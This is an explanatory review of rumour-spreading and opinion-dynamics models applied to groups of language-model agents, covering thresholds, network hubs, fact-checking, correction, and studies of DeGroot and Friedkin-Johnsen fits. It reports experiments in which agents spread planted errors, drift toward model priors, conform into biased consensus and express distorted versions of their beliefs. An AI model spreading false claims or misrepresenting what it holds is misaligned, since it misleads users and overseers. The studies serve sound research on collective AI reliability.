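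The model has no threshold only when the claim is new. Suppose that some agents already know about the fake wristband and won't repeat the claim. With equal rates, the number of spreaders then grows only if more than half of the population is ignorant, so warning just over half of the agents in advance would keep the claim from taking off. Belen and Pearce, in *Rumours with general initial conditions*, analyse how the outcome depends on the initial shares of all three groups.

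Forgetting creates a threshold too. In the model from *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks* (Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues, 2008), a spreader can also stop without meeting anyone, at a rate δ, as an agent might when its session ends or its memory file drops the claim. This can happen even when hardly any other agent knows the claim. If each agent has about k links and an ignorant catches the claim from a neighbouring spreader at rate λ, the claim takes off only if λk/δ is greater than 1. The rate of stifling does not affect this threshold, because stifling is negligible while the claim is rare.

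### Linked communities, bubbles and hubs

Agents do not usually meet at random across a whole population. Ducasse divides the population into communities, each linked to a limited number of others, and lets the rates of spreading and stopping differ between them. If spreaders judge how well known the claim is only by their own community, the claim always reaches every community, however few it starts in, but never reaches everyone in any of them.

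The proof gives upper and lower limits on the share of each community's initial ignorants that never hear the claim. For community j, this share is at most e^(−Σ(α_i/β_i)), where the sum runs over j and its neighbours, α_i is the rate at which spreaders in community i convert ignorants in j, and β_i is the rate at which spreaders in i stop. The lower limit has a similar formula. For an isolated community with equal rates, the limits are 13.5% and 36.8%, and the classical 20.3% lies between them.

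Differences between communities therefore change how many agents hear a claim and how soon, but a community of sceptics cannot stop it from reaching the others. The theorem requires every link to carry the claim at some minimum rate, so it does not cover a community that passes nothing on. Ducasse also shows that the claim moves through the network like a wave and gives upper and lower limits for its speed.

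The result is weaker if spreaders also take distant communities into account. For example, an agent might search the whole web for the Apollo-9, find it widely discussed and decide that it isn't worth mentioning. Ducasse proves that the claim still reaches communities arbitrarily far from its origin, but it may barely spread in some of those in between.

Simulations of 500 communities in a line show how this could happen. When spreaders considered only their own community, the claim ended up equally well known everywhere except near its origin. When they looked six communities away, ripples appeared near the origin but soon faded. When they looked twelve away, the ripples persisted, leaving bubbles where many agents had heard the claim, separated by stretches where few had. Spreaders just ahead of the wave stop early because they can see how well known the claim already is behind them. Further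 ahead, spreaders can't see this, so the claim spreads widely again. Ducasse conjectures that such patterns can last, which the simulations support but do not prove.

Agents can also differ in how many links they have. Nekovee and colleagues solved their equations for two types of network, each with a million members and an average of seven links per member. In one type, most members had close to seven links. In the other, called scale-free, most had few links and a small number of hubs had very many. The threshold created by forgetting was much lower in the network with hubs, and it approaches zero as such a network grows without limit.

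Hubs speed up a claim's early spread, but their effect on its final reach depends on why spreaders stop. When spreaders stopped only by forgetting, the claim reached half the members in nearly half the time it took without hubs, and it reached more members in the end. When they stopped only by meeting informed members, hubs again sped up the start, but fewer members heard the claim in total. This happens because hubs hear the claim and become stiflers early, then discourage the many spreaders that contact them.

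The hair-trigger effect can also fail when most links are local. Nekovee and colleagues cite simulations by Zanette in which a rumour on such a network died out close to its origin unless enough of the links were random. This is consistent with Ducasse's theorem, which treats each community as a continuous quantity and so excludes the possibility that a few unlucky meetings end the rumour, as they can among a handful of individual agents.

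### When hearers can reject the claim

In the classical model, every ignorant that hears the claim starts to spread it. Suppose instead that an ignorant accepts the claim with probability p and becomes a spreader, and otherwise rejects it and stays silent. Suppose also that a spreader that meets a rejecter learns that the claim is old news, just as it would from a stifler. With α and β equal to 1, the equation for the spreaders becomes

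I′ = pSI − I(1 − S)

Dividing by S′ and integrating as before gives I = (1 + p)(1 − S) + ln S, so the share that never hears solves

(1 + p)(1 − S) + ln S = 0

Of the agents that hear, a share p accept. The table gives the outcome for several values.

| Chance of accepting | Hear the claim | Accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 9% |
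| 0.1 | 18% | 2% |

With p = 0.5, the share that never hears the claim is 0.417. Halving the chance of acceptance from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share that accepts by much more than half, from 80% to 29%, because each rejection removes a future spreader as well as a believer and adds an agent that discourages others from spreading the claim. There is still no threshold value of p below which the claim fails to take off, since 1 + p is greater than 1 for any positive p. But rejection does make advance warnings more effective. With p = 0.5, warning a third of the agents is enough to keep the claim from taking off.

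Rejection reduces the claim's reach only because spreaders stop spreading it when they meet agents that have already heard it, including rejecters. If meeting a rejecter had no effect on a spreader, each rejecter would protect only itself. The claim would then reach 80% of the population whatever the value of p, and with p = 0.5 it would convince 40% instead of 29%.

The equation for a single p is an established result. Lebensztayn and colleagues, who call agents that hear a rumour and never pass it on "uninterested", proved that the random version of the model settles on these proportions as the population grows. Their formulas also cover spreaders that may persist after meeting an informed agent. If agents accept the claim half the time and each such meeting stops a spreader only half the time, their effects on reach cancel out, so the claim again reaches 80% of the population and convinces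 40%.

### Mixing credulous and sceptical agents

Now suppose that half of the agents accept with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. This is a worked extension of the equation, and Lebensztayn and colleagues do not treat it. Write S₁ for the share of ignorants that are credulous and S₂ for the share that are sceptical, both as shares of the whole population. Everyone is equally likely to meet a spreader, so both kinds of ignorant hear the claim at the same rate:

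S₁′ = −S₁I and S₂′ = −S₂I

The two groups start equal and shrink at the same rate, so S₁ and S₂ are each always half of S. New spreaders therefore appear at the rate 0.9S₁I + 0.1S₂I = 0.5SI. This is the same rate as when every agent accepts with probability 0.5, so the totals are also the same, with 58% of agents hearing the claim and 29% accepting it. About 52% of the credulous agents accept it, compared with 6% of the sceptical ones. In a well-mixed population, the average chance of acceptance determines the totals, and variation between agents affects only which of them are misled.

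This holds only if all agents mix freely and credulous agents have no more contacts than sceptical ones. If the two halves never met, and the claim started in both, 77% of the credulous half and 18% of the sceptical half would hear it. Across the whole population, 47% would hear it and 35% would accept it. Mixing the two groups therefore exposes more agents to the claim but convinces fewer.

The same arithmetic shows when model diversity could help. Suppose that all agents run on one model, which accepts half of all false claims with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Averaged over many claims, 35% of the agents accept a claim. Now suppose that half of the agents run on a second model with these probabilities reversed, so that it is likely to accept the claims the first model usually rejects. The average acceptance probability is then 0.5 for every claim, and 29% of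 the agents accept it, a modest improvement even though the models are vulnerable to different claims. If both models are vulnerable to the same claims, the figure stays at 35%.

Besides discouraging spreaders by already knowing the claim, rejecters could act as fact-checkers, as they do in the model in Rovira (2026), *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation*. A spreader stops as soon as it meets a checker, but other informed individuals stop it only after contacts in several separate periods, usually two or three. A checker that meets a spreader may also begin to doubt itself and fall silent, with a probability of 25% in the simulations.

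Rovira found that when a larger share of hearers became checkers, more of the population ended up either ignorant of the claim or checking it, though the increase was not proportional. More frequent contacts shortened the process but hardly changed the combined size of these two groups. The model assumes that checkers are always right about what is false, which would not hold for language models that share a misconception. Rovira also derives a threshold from the average number of hearers a spreader converts in one time step. This calculation counts each spreader for only one step, but spreaders in the model remain active until other informed individuals stop them.

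### Correction brings back the threshold

An agent that has accepted a claim may later check it and change its mind. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, add this possibility in a model designed for groups of language-model agents. They follow a single false claim and classify each agent by what its messages show:

- Susceptible: the claim is not in the agent's active record, and neither is a correction.
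- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but has not asserted it.
- Infectious: the agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true.
- Corrected: the agent explicitly rejects the claim and still has the correction available.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim and becomes infectious or rejects it and becomes corrected. An infectious agent can become corrected later. A susceptible agent can also become corrected without being exposed, by checking the claim in advance. An agent can lose a correction, for instance when the correction drops out of its context, and become susceptible again.

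This model has a threshold for the same reason as one with forgetting. An infectious agent corrects itself at a steady rate even if it meets nobody else who knows the claim, so correction works from the start. Niu and colleagues summarise the balance in an invasion factor, the average number of new infectious agents that each infectious agent produces while the claim is still rare. If all agents are alike and have the same number of links, it is

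R = q × τ × k

Here q is the chance that a contacted agent then asserts the claim, τ is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes each neighbour before correcting itself, and k is the number of links. The claim tends to spread if R is above 1. With q = 1/3, τ = 0.12 and k = 16, R is 0.64, so the claim tends to die out. Checking in advance lowers q. If agents check at the same rate as they lose corrections, half of them are protected at any time, which halves R.

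When agents differ, Niu and colleagues make a table of how strongly each agent would infect every other agent, and the invasion factor, R, is the table's largest eigenvalue. We can use this to test the result about averages again. Suppose every agent has 16 links with τ = 0.12, and q is 0.6 for half of the agents and 0.1 for the rest. If every agent has eight neighbours of each kind, R is 0.67, the same as if every agent had the average q of 0.35. If agents are linked only to their own kind, R is 1.15 among the credulous ones, and the claim can take hold there. The same mixture of agents can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on who is linked to whom.

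### Enough links to be right, few enough to contain errors

Links also let agents compare evidence. To measure this benefit, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent has one private signal, which is correct with probability 0.65, and receives one independent signal from each neighbour. The agent then goes with the majority. In a network of 32 agents, each needs at least 16 links to be right 90% of the time. But R must stay below 1 to contain errors, which limits the number of links. With τ = 0.12, the two requirements combine as follows.

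| Chance q of asserting the claim | Links that contain errors | Links that do both |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | up to 12 | none |

In the last row, no network is both accurate enough and safe enough. Niu and colleagues prove this for all connected networks of the given size, including uneven ones, because R is always at least q × τ times the smallest number of links any agent has. The accuracy requirement depends on the signals being independent. If models share errors, extra links improve accuracy less than calculated, but they still expose more agents to false claims.

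In a group of this size, an invasion factor (R) above the threshold of 1 makes an outbreak more likely but does not guarantee one, and outbreaks can still occur when R is below 1. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of 32-agent networks and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents had asserted the claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of the runs with 16 links (R = 0.64) and 19.6% of those with 30 links (R = 1.2). With q = 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%.

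The upper limit on links assumes that each additional link adds exposure, as in a group chat, where a message affects each reader just as much when there are more readers. Niu and colleagues also consider senders who divide a fixed total exposure among their recipients, roughly as an agent does if it can write only a certain number of individual messages. If this total is b for every sender, the invasion factor is q × b in every network where all agents send to someone and are equally susceptible. Doubling the number of links then halves the strength of each one and leaves the claim's early growth unchanged.

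The network can still affect how an outbreak develops later. In the simulations with a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 for every number of links, but the frequency of outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. It is therefore hard to interpret a comparison of sparse and dense groups of agents without knowing whether the dense groups also exchanged more messages.

### Six copies of grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also tested the effect of links on real language-model agents. They used six copies of xAI's grok-4.3, with no memory of earlier tasks, and connected them in a ring with two links per agent, a denser network with four, and a complete network with five. The agents answered 36 questions about fictional situations, each with two possible answers. In every trial, the researchers made one agent assert the wrong answer and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

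| Links per agent | Neighbours converted on average | Share of exposed neighbours converted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third |

More links led to more conversions only because they exposed more agents. For 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error keep spreading until it stopped. It reached an average of 20% of the other five agents in the ring and 33% in both denser networks, so the fifth link made no difference to the final reach.

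The experiment is weak evidence of how readily grok-4.3 believes false claims, because all 420 decisions matched a comparison of the two sources' stated reliabilities. Each agent had a private source that supported the right answer, with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. The false message from a neighbour always had a stated reliability of 0.80. The agents with sources at 0.74 and 0.78 adopted the false answer, the agent at 0.80 said it was unsure, and the other three kept the right answer.

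Two of the six reliability levels were below 0.80, so the design set the conversion rate at one third, and multiplying that rate by two, four or five links gives the reported averages. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, this was a controlled test of whether the agents followed instructions. It confirms that the mechanism works as described when agents follow the rule, but not that they would follow such a rule without being shown the reliabilities. All six agents also ran on the same model, so the test did not examine the effect of model diversity.

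### Error cascades in working groups of agents

Xie and colleagues fitted a similar model to records of groups in which they had planted an error. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability δ. An agent that has not adopted it catches it with probability β from each adopter whose output it reads. A rare error grows if β times the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (a table of ones and zeros showing who reads whom) is greater than δ. This test fails for a strictly one-way chain of agents, where the eigenvalue is zero but an error can still travel from one end to the other.

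Across four ways of connecting the agents, the fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ never exceeded 0.025, meaning that agents that had adopted the error dropped it at most about once in 40 rounds. The error eventually reached between 82% and 100% of the agents. The model has a threshold, but with so little correction, it gave these groups almost no protection.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports a less extreme case with naturally occurring errors. A mixed group of six agents discussed 1,317 questions from two standard test sets over five rounds. Without safeguards, the effective reproduction number of unsupported claims was 1.08, just above the threshold of 1. Jamshidi then added outside fact-checking, trust weights that changed with the agents' reliability, limits on interaction, and isolation of unreliable agents. The reproduction number fell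 to 0.81, and the share of claims that were false and unsupported fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. The group was mixed in both conditions, so diversity alone was not enough to bring the reproduction number below 1.

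## Networks of language models compared with DeGroot's forecast

For a connected group with a known trust matrix, DeGroot's equation forecasts how fast disagreement will shrink and what the group will finally believe. Yazici and colleagues tested both forecasts on networks of language-model agents. The forecast of speed was good, but the forecast of the final belief was no better than guessing, because the agents drifted towards views that depended on the topic and hardly at all on their initial views.

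### Twenty agents and eight topics

Each network had 20 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each discussion lasted 80 rounds. The topics were Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. An opening prompt told each agent to impersonate someone who loved, hated or felt neutral about the topic, with equal probability. In every later round, each agent read its own last message and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one.

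Most of the networks were random graphs, in which every possible link has the same chance of existing. A few were rings or fully connected groups. The researchers set the trust matrix by telling "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 0.60, with the rest divided equally among the neighbours. Because these weights came from the design, DeGroot's forecast needed only the opening opinions from the conversation. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano scored the stance of every message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

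### The right speed and the wrong endpoint

In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' scores started at about 0.4 and shrank exponentially towards about 0.1. Across all 315 discussions in the main experiment, it averaged 0.083 at the end. Giving the weights as numbers seems to have helped the agents agree. In 108 further discussions, the prompts described agents as self-confident or open-minded but gave no numerical weights, and the final standard deviation was twice as large, at 0.165.

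Agents in denser networks agreed faster, as the theory predicts. For a more exact test, Yazici and colleagues ran another 113 discussions with a wider range of self-weights and measured how many rounds disagreement took to halve. On average, these halving times closely followed the formula based on the second-largest eigenvalue of the trust matrix.

DeGroot's forecast of the agents' final opinions had a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on a scale 1 unit long. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

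These figures show little about the effect of starting opinions, because the starting averages varied too little. Twenty opinions drawn with equal probability from 0, 0.5 and 1 nearly always average close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so DeGroot's forecast for almost every network was a consensus near the middle. The large error means that many groups ended well to one side of that forecast.

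In another 150 discussions, on Bitcoin and veganism, the researchers gave each group a large majority for or against. Under DeGroot's equation, such a majority will normally prevail. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the drift was towards approval. Both topics used the same model and prompts, so a general tendency to be agreeable or negative cannot explain the results. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the drift comes from the model's training, and they saw similar biases in models other than Gemini.

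### How a weak pull can change the endpoint but hardly the speed

A model prior is the view on a topic to which a language model tends to return because of its training. Adding one to DeGroot's equation shows how the forecast of speed can succeed while the forecast of the endpoint fails. Suppose that in each round every agent puts a small weight c on the same prior b and the rest on the usual average:

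x(t+1) = (1 − c) W x(t) + c b

In the long run, each round now multiplies disagreement by (1 − c)|λ2| instead of |λ2|. Each round also multiplies the distance between the group's influence-weighted average opinion and b by 1 − c, so the average moves towards b. The group eventually agrees on b, however small c is and whatever the starting opinions or trust matrix.

If c = 0.03 and |λ2| = 0.8, the halving time falls only from 3.1 rounds to 2.7, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. By round 12, disagreement has fallen by about 95%, but the group has moved only 31% of the way from DeGroot's forecast to the prior, compared with 91% by round 80. An experimenter who stopped at round 12 might conclude that DeGroot's equation had predicted the endpoint fairly well.

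These values are illustrative. Yazici and colleagues did not fit this equation, but their result on speed suggests that the pull in each round was weak. With c = 0.3, the halving time would have fallen from 3.1 rounds to 1.2.

### Eight equations and three small models

Probine and colleagues measured the pull by fitting equations to the conversations of 30 agents. All the agents in a network ran on the same small open-weight model, either Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) or Gemma 3 (4 billion). They discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control, and each started with one of five stances ranging from complete opposition to strong belief. Agents posted one at a time in random order, after reading up to ten of their neighbours' posts.

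For each combination of model and topic, the researchers fitted eight equations to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. The fullest equation is

next opinion = λ_self × own current opinion + λ_neigh × average of neighbours' opinions + λ_0 × own starting opinion + λ_b × b

The four weights add up to 1, and b is a single opinion shared by all the agents. The "bias term", λ_b × b, represents the pull towards a model prior. The average of the neighbours' opinions can give more weight to like-minded neighbours. The other seven equations drop one or more of these features, and two of them leave out the neighbours.

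Adding the bias term and attachment to the starting opinion to DeGroot's equation reduced the error in the predicted mean opinion by these amounts:

| | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 81% | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen3 | 56% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 | 14% | 24% | 85% |

Nearly all of this improvement came from the bias term, since attachment to the starting opinion made almost no difference by itself. Adding a preference for like-minded neighbours reduced the error by up to 15% in equations without the bias term, but by very little in equations that had it. The improvement was in predicting the average opinion. No equation was much better than DeGroot's at predicting how much opinions varied, and for Gemma on climate change the bias term made the prediction of the whole distribution slightly worse.

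The fitted weights varied between models and topics within these ranges:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Own current opinion | 0.60–0.70 |
| Model prior | 0.17–0.37 |
| Neighbours' opinions | 0.004–0.17 |
| Own starting opinion | 0–0.04 |

The weight on the current opinion mainly reflects the length of the time step the researchers chose. Where opinions end up depends on the relative sizes of the other weights, which differed greatly between models. On gun control, Llama's weights were 0.29 on its prior and 0.004 on its neighbours, while Gemma's were about 0.17 on each. In most cases, the two equations without neighbours predicted the mean opinion about as well as the fuller ones. Much of what looks like persuasion in these networks may therefore be 30 agents separately returning to the same view.

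The tiny weight on starting opinions is surprising because the prompt restated each agent's assigned stance before every post, which should have acted as a Friedkin-Johnsen anchor. Starting opinions may carry more weight in more capable models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss electric-car subsidies for 20 rounds, with one model per group. Every agent answered a six-item questionnaire after each round, so nobody had to infer its opinion from its posts.

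The Friedkin-Johnsen equation fitted GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 best in all five repetitions. An equation with a pull towards a common point fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash best in four of five, and one with a push towards the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best in all five. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading equations fitted too similarly to identify a best one. Plain DeGroot averaging was not clearly the best fit for any of the six models. However, the best-fitting equation changed for some models when the topic was a four-day working week or when the groups were larger. The ranking of the models by how much disagreement remained was more stable.

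### What the bias term may contain

Probine and colleagues warn against treating the bias term as a trait of the language model. They call it "an effective modeling component" that may combine the model's prior with the effects of prompts, alignment training, the wording typical of a topic and the method of measuring stance.

The measurement method is a concern. A program scored each post by comparing it with one text that supported the statement under discussion and one that denied it. The scores correlated moderately with human ratings of 100 Llama posts about climate change, and were noisier for posts that expressed scepticism. If the program tends to miss scepticism, a group can seem to drift towards agreement when its members have not changed their positions.

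Drift can also arise when agents put opinions into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose numerical beliefs are kept in a layer separate from the language model, so that researchers can compare each belief with the message expressing it. All four of the models tested distorted the beliefs they expressed. GPT models exaggerated in both directions, Llama shifted everything downwards and Claude amplified negative opinions. In groups that followed DeGroot's rule, lopsided distortions built up over 20 rounds into a confident consensus far from the correct reference value. Agents anchored to their starting beliefs stayed much closer to that value.

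A pull of this kind can occur without a settled view on the topic. But a distortion that always pushes opinions down could not by itself explain why the Gemini agents turned against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, because it would lower opinions on every topic.

### A closer fit to DeGroot

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results much more favourable to DeGroot. They ran 20-round discussions among five agents using the same model, each with a different starting stance, and fitted DeGroot's equation to the scores. The total remaining error ranged from 0.009 for DeepSeek V3, whose agents followed the equation almost perfectly, to 1.10 for Mistral Large, whose agents were far from it. The error was 0.11 for Qwen 2.5, 0.33 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for Llama 3.3.

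The topic may explain part of the contrast with the Gemini experiments. He and colleagues asked "What kind of person is Noah?" because they wanted a fictional subject about which the models would have no prior knowledge. If training makes agents depart from DeGroot's forecast, it should have had little effect on their answers about Noah.

The two studies also used the equation differently. Yazici and colleagues fixed the trust weights in the prompts and forecast the outcome from the opening opinions. He and colleagues estimated the weights from the conversation, then measured how well the equation reproduced each round of that same conversation. A trust matrix for five agents has 20 free entries, and a 20-round discussion provides only 95 scores after the first round to fit them. A weak pull towards a prior is also hard to detect in a single round, even if it determines the outcome after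 80.

Early agreement also lowers the error, because once all five agents hold the same opinion and keep repeating it, any trust matrix predicts the next round perfectly. DeepSeek's small error is therefore compatible with averaging, but it does not show that anyone could have forecast the group's final opinion.

The Friedkin-Johnsen equation left a larger error than DeGroot's for all five models, even though it contains DeGroot's equation as a special case. This was possible because He and colleagues fitted the two equations to different conversations. In the Friedkin-Johnsen runs, the agents' starting opinions stayed in their prompts throughout.

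Another experiment used a mixed group with one agent on each of the five models. In the DeGroot conversation, DeepSeek V3's fitted trust weights were 0.76 for Qwen 2.5, 0.24 for Mistral Large and 0 for itself. In the Friedkin-Johnsen conversation, they were 0 for Qwen, 0.66 for Mistral and 0.34 for itself. Weights that change this much are a poor guide to which models trust one another. Each model also had its own fixed starting stance, so the fit cannot distinguish discounting another model from discounting an extreme opinion.

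### Beliefs outside the starting range

Under both DeGroot's equation and Friedkin and Johnsen's, beliefs stay within the range of the group's starting beliefs. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this on a task with right answers, partly in reply to He and colleagues. Given a list of symptoms, three agents running the same model chose among 42 diseases. They then revised their probabilities over five rounds, each reading one other agent's answer.

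In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the agents' probability for Covid, the correct answer, rose from about 0.60 to 0.93. Agents' confidence in the correct answer rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of the Llama runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3 32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. The difference between models depends on that cut-off. With a margin of 0.02, all three exceeded the starting range in about 75% of runs.

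Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that keeps pulling an agent toward it and may differ from the agent's first answer. They fitted the anchors on some runs and used them to predict others. For Llama, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in the changes from round to round, against about 5% for either classical equation. For gpt-oss-20b, they made the predictions worse. The strength of the pull was nearly the same in all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36, but Llama's anchors lay far outside the range of its first answers, while the other models' anchors mostly lay near that range. If the anchor is the same as the first answer, the result is the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which would reconcile these results with the good fits that He and colleagues obtained. Still, the evidence for a hidden anchor is strong for only one of the three models.

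Groups move toward the anchor whether or not it is correct. Llama's groups moved the most and reached the right diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) directly measured how eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters updated their beliefs in 73,080 controlled exchanges. The claims included true statements and popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each exchange gave a model a prior belief and a message from a peer, and Dhayalkar read the revised belief from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits of its answer. The revised belief often fell outside the interval between the model's prior belief and its peer's, and sometimes moved away from the peer's. DeGroot's trust matrix cannot represent such updates because its weights cannot be negative.

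When Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents using the measured rules, network structure explained almost none of the variation in their final opinions. The models' own drift and the wording of the messages explained far more. This result conflicts less with the Gemini experiments than the paper's title suggests, because in those experiments, too, the network predicted how fast the agents agreed but not what they agreed on.

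Groups running on four of the eight models ended up confidently believing false claims. Even a small drift in each exchange can lead to this result. If every exchange raises the group's average belief by 0.01, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 70 exchanges.

Priors can also favour the truth. Probine and colleagues checked their stance scores on climate change using the statement that human activities cause it, and the fitted prior for that topic leaned towards agreement in all three models. The Gemini agents' topics were matters of opinion, so it is impossible to say whether their drift made them more or less accurate. On a factual claim, a prior towards the truth would correct a single-model group that began by believing a falsehood, and a prior towards the falsehood would mislead a group that began with the right answer.

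### Two models with different priors

All the networks of Yazici and colleagues and of Probine and colleagues ran on one model at a time, so every agent had the same prior. What follows for a mixed pair is an extrapolation from the fitted equation. Suppose that agents A and B run on different models and discuss a false claim. Each puts a weight of 0.6 on its own current belief, 0.1 on the other's belief and 0.3 on its model's prior, which is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. These weights fall within the fitted ranges. When the beliefs stop changing,

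x_A = 0.6 x_A + 0.1 x_B + 0.3 × 0.9

x_B = 0.6 x_B + 0.1 x_A + 0.3 × 0.1

Adding the two equations gives x_A + x_B = 1, and subtracting them gives x_A − x_B = 0.48, so A settles at 0.74 and B at 0.26. These values don't depend on the starting beliefs, so the agents end up on opposite sides of 0.5 even if both start there. The final gap between their beliefs is 0.48, compared with 0.8 between their priors, and further conversation doesn't narrow it.

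Two agents whose models both have a prior of 0.9 settle at 0.9, even if they started at 0.1, and two with priors of 0.1 settle at 0.1. Unlike in plain DeGroot averaging, a mixed pair, with one prior of 0.9 and one of 0.1, never agrees, and one agent keeps doubting the false claim.

How much disagreement survives depends on the weight each agent puts on its prior, v, relative to the weight it puts on the other agent, w. The final gap between their beliefs is the gap between their priors multiplied by v/(v + 2w). With the weights fitted to Llama on gun control, the pair would settle at 0.89 and 0.11, close to their priors. With Gemma's weights on the same topic, they would settle at 0.64 and 0.36. In every case the two beliefs average 0.5, as the priors do, so mixing models in this way preserves disagreement but does not make the pair more accurate on average than its priors.

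*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) comes closest to testing the extrapolation. Three agents repeatedly chose between two options after seeing one another's choices. Okawa used groups that ran entirely on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3 to estimate each model's bias and tendency to conform, then used these values to predict how mixed groups would behave. The predictions closely matched the results. On a scale from −1 (all choose one option) to 1 (all choose the other), average outcomes ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones.

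Mixed groups therefore reached a weaker consensus, as the two-agent calculation suggests. In Okawa's equation, agents switch between options with some probability instead of averaging beliefs, so the result supports the general idea but not the particular numbers. The options also had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixed groups would be less likely to accept something false.

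The benefit also requires the priors to differ. The fitted biases in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tend to point the same way across models, especially models of the same family. A pair with priors of 0.9 and 0.7 may therefore be more typical than one with 0.9 and 0.1. With the same weights as before, the first pair would settle at 0.86 and 0.74, and neither agent would doubt the claim.

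## One model in many roles: diversity by persona

Persona diversity is the easiest kind to create, because it takes only a few extra lines in each agent's prompt. But agents that share a model may lose their differences even before they talk to one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss separately from any loss caused by discussion, by pairing every group discussion with a run in which the same agents did not interact.

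### Twenty-five roles, together and alone

In each run, all 25 agents used the same small open-weight model, either Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They played eight roles, including a nurse, a factory worker, a shop owner and a retiree, each with its own angle on the topic. On climate policy, for instance, the retiree worried about energy bills. The prompts told 13 of the agents to favour information that supported their beliefs. Starting stances were set on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), with twelve agents on each side and one neutral.

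The agents spent ten rounds discussing abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether a country's politics should move to the left. In each round, they read their own last message and those of their neighbours, then wrote two or three new sentences. Fadel and colleagues used three networks:

- a fully connected one, in which everyone read everyone else;
- a "small world", in which agents on a ring read about six others, mostly nearby;
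- two dense communities with few links between them.

In the solo runs, the same agents began with the same first-round messages but afterwards saw only their own earlier text. Another model, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), scored the stance in each message. Its label matched a human annotator's for 62% of 1,473 messages and was within one step of it for 92.5%.

### What conversation adds

Fadel and colleagues measured diversity by the variance of the stances, which is 0 when all agents hold the same stance and 1 when half are at each extreme. Even when the agents were alone, this variance fell by 44% on average. Nearly all of the drop came in the second round, and the prompts may have caused some of it, since only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance.

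Groups lost more variance than the solo runs did, with losses of 86% in the fully connected network, 82% in the two communities and 70% in the small world. They ended with less variance than the matching solo run in 98 of 108 comparisons. Without the solo runs, an observer would have attributed the whole loss to conversation. By round ten, the roles had also nearly vanished from the text, and a simple classifier could identify an agent's role from its message only 18% of the time, compared with 16% by chance.

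In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 in the solo runs, so conversation made agents more extreme. Results differed by model, and no group running on Qwen reached full consensus.

All three models are small. The larger models that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested might keep more of their variety, since several of them stayed closer to their starting opinions.

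### Why averaging does not lead to an extreme

Under DeGroot's equation, a group that starts evenly balanced and weights everyone equally should settle near neutral. Unequal weights can shift the consensus, but they cannot move it all the way to an extreme if every agent gives some weight to everyone it reads. Only four agents started at "strongly for", and each would need about 32 times as much influence as each of the other 21 to bring the consensus closer to that label than to "moderately for".

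The Friedkin-Johnsen equation does no better. The prompt reminded agents of their starting belief in every round, which should have preserved some disagreement under that equation. A model prior could pull a group to one side, but agents with the same prior became more moderate in the solo runs.

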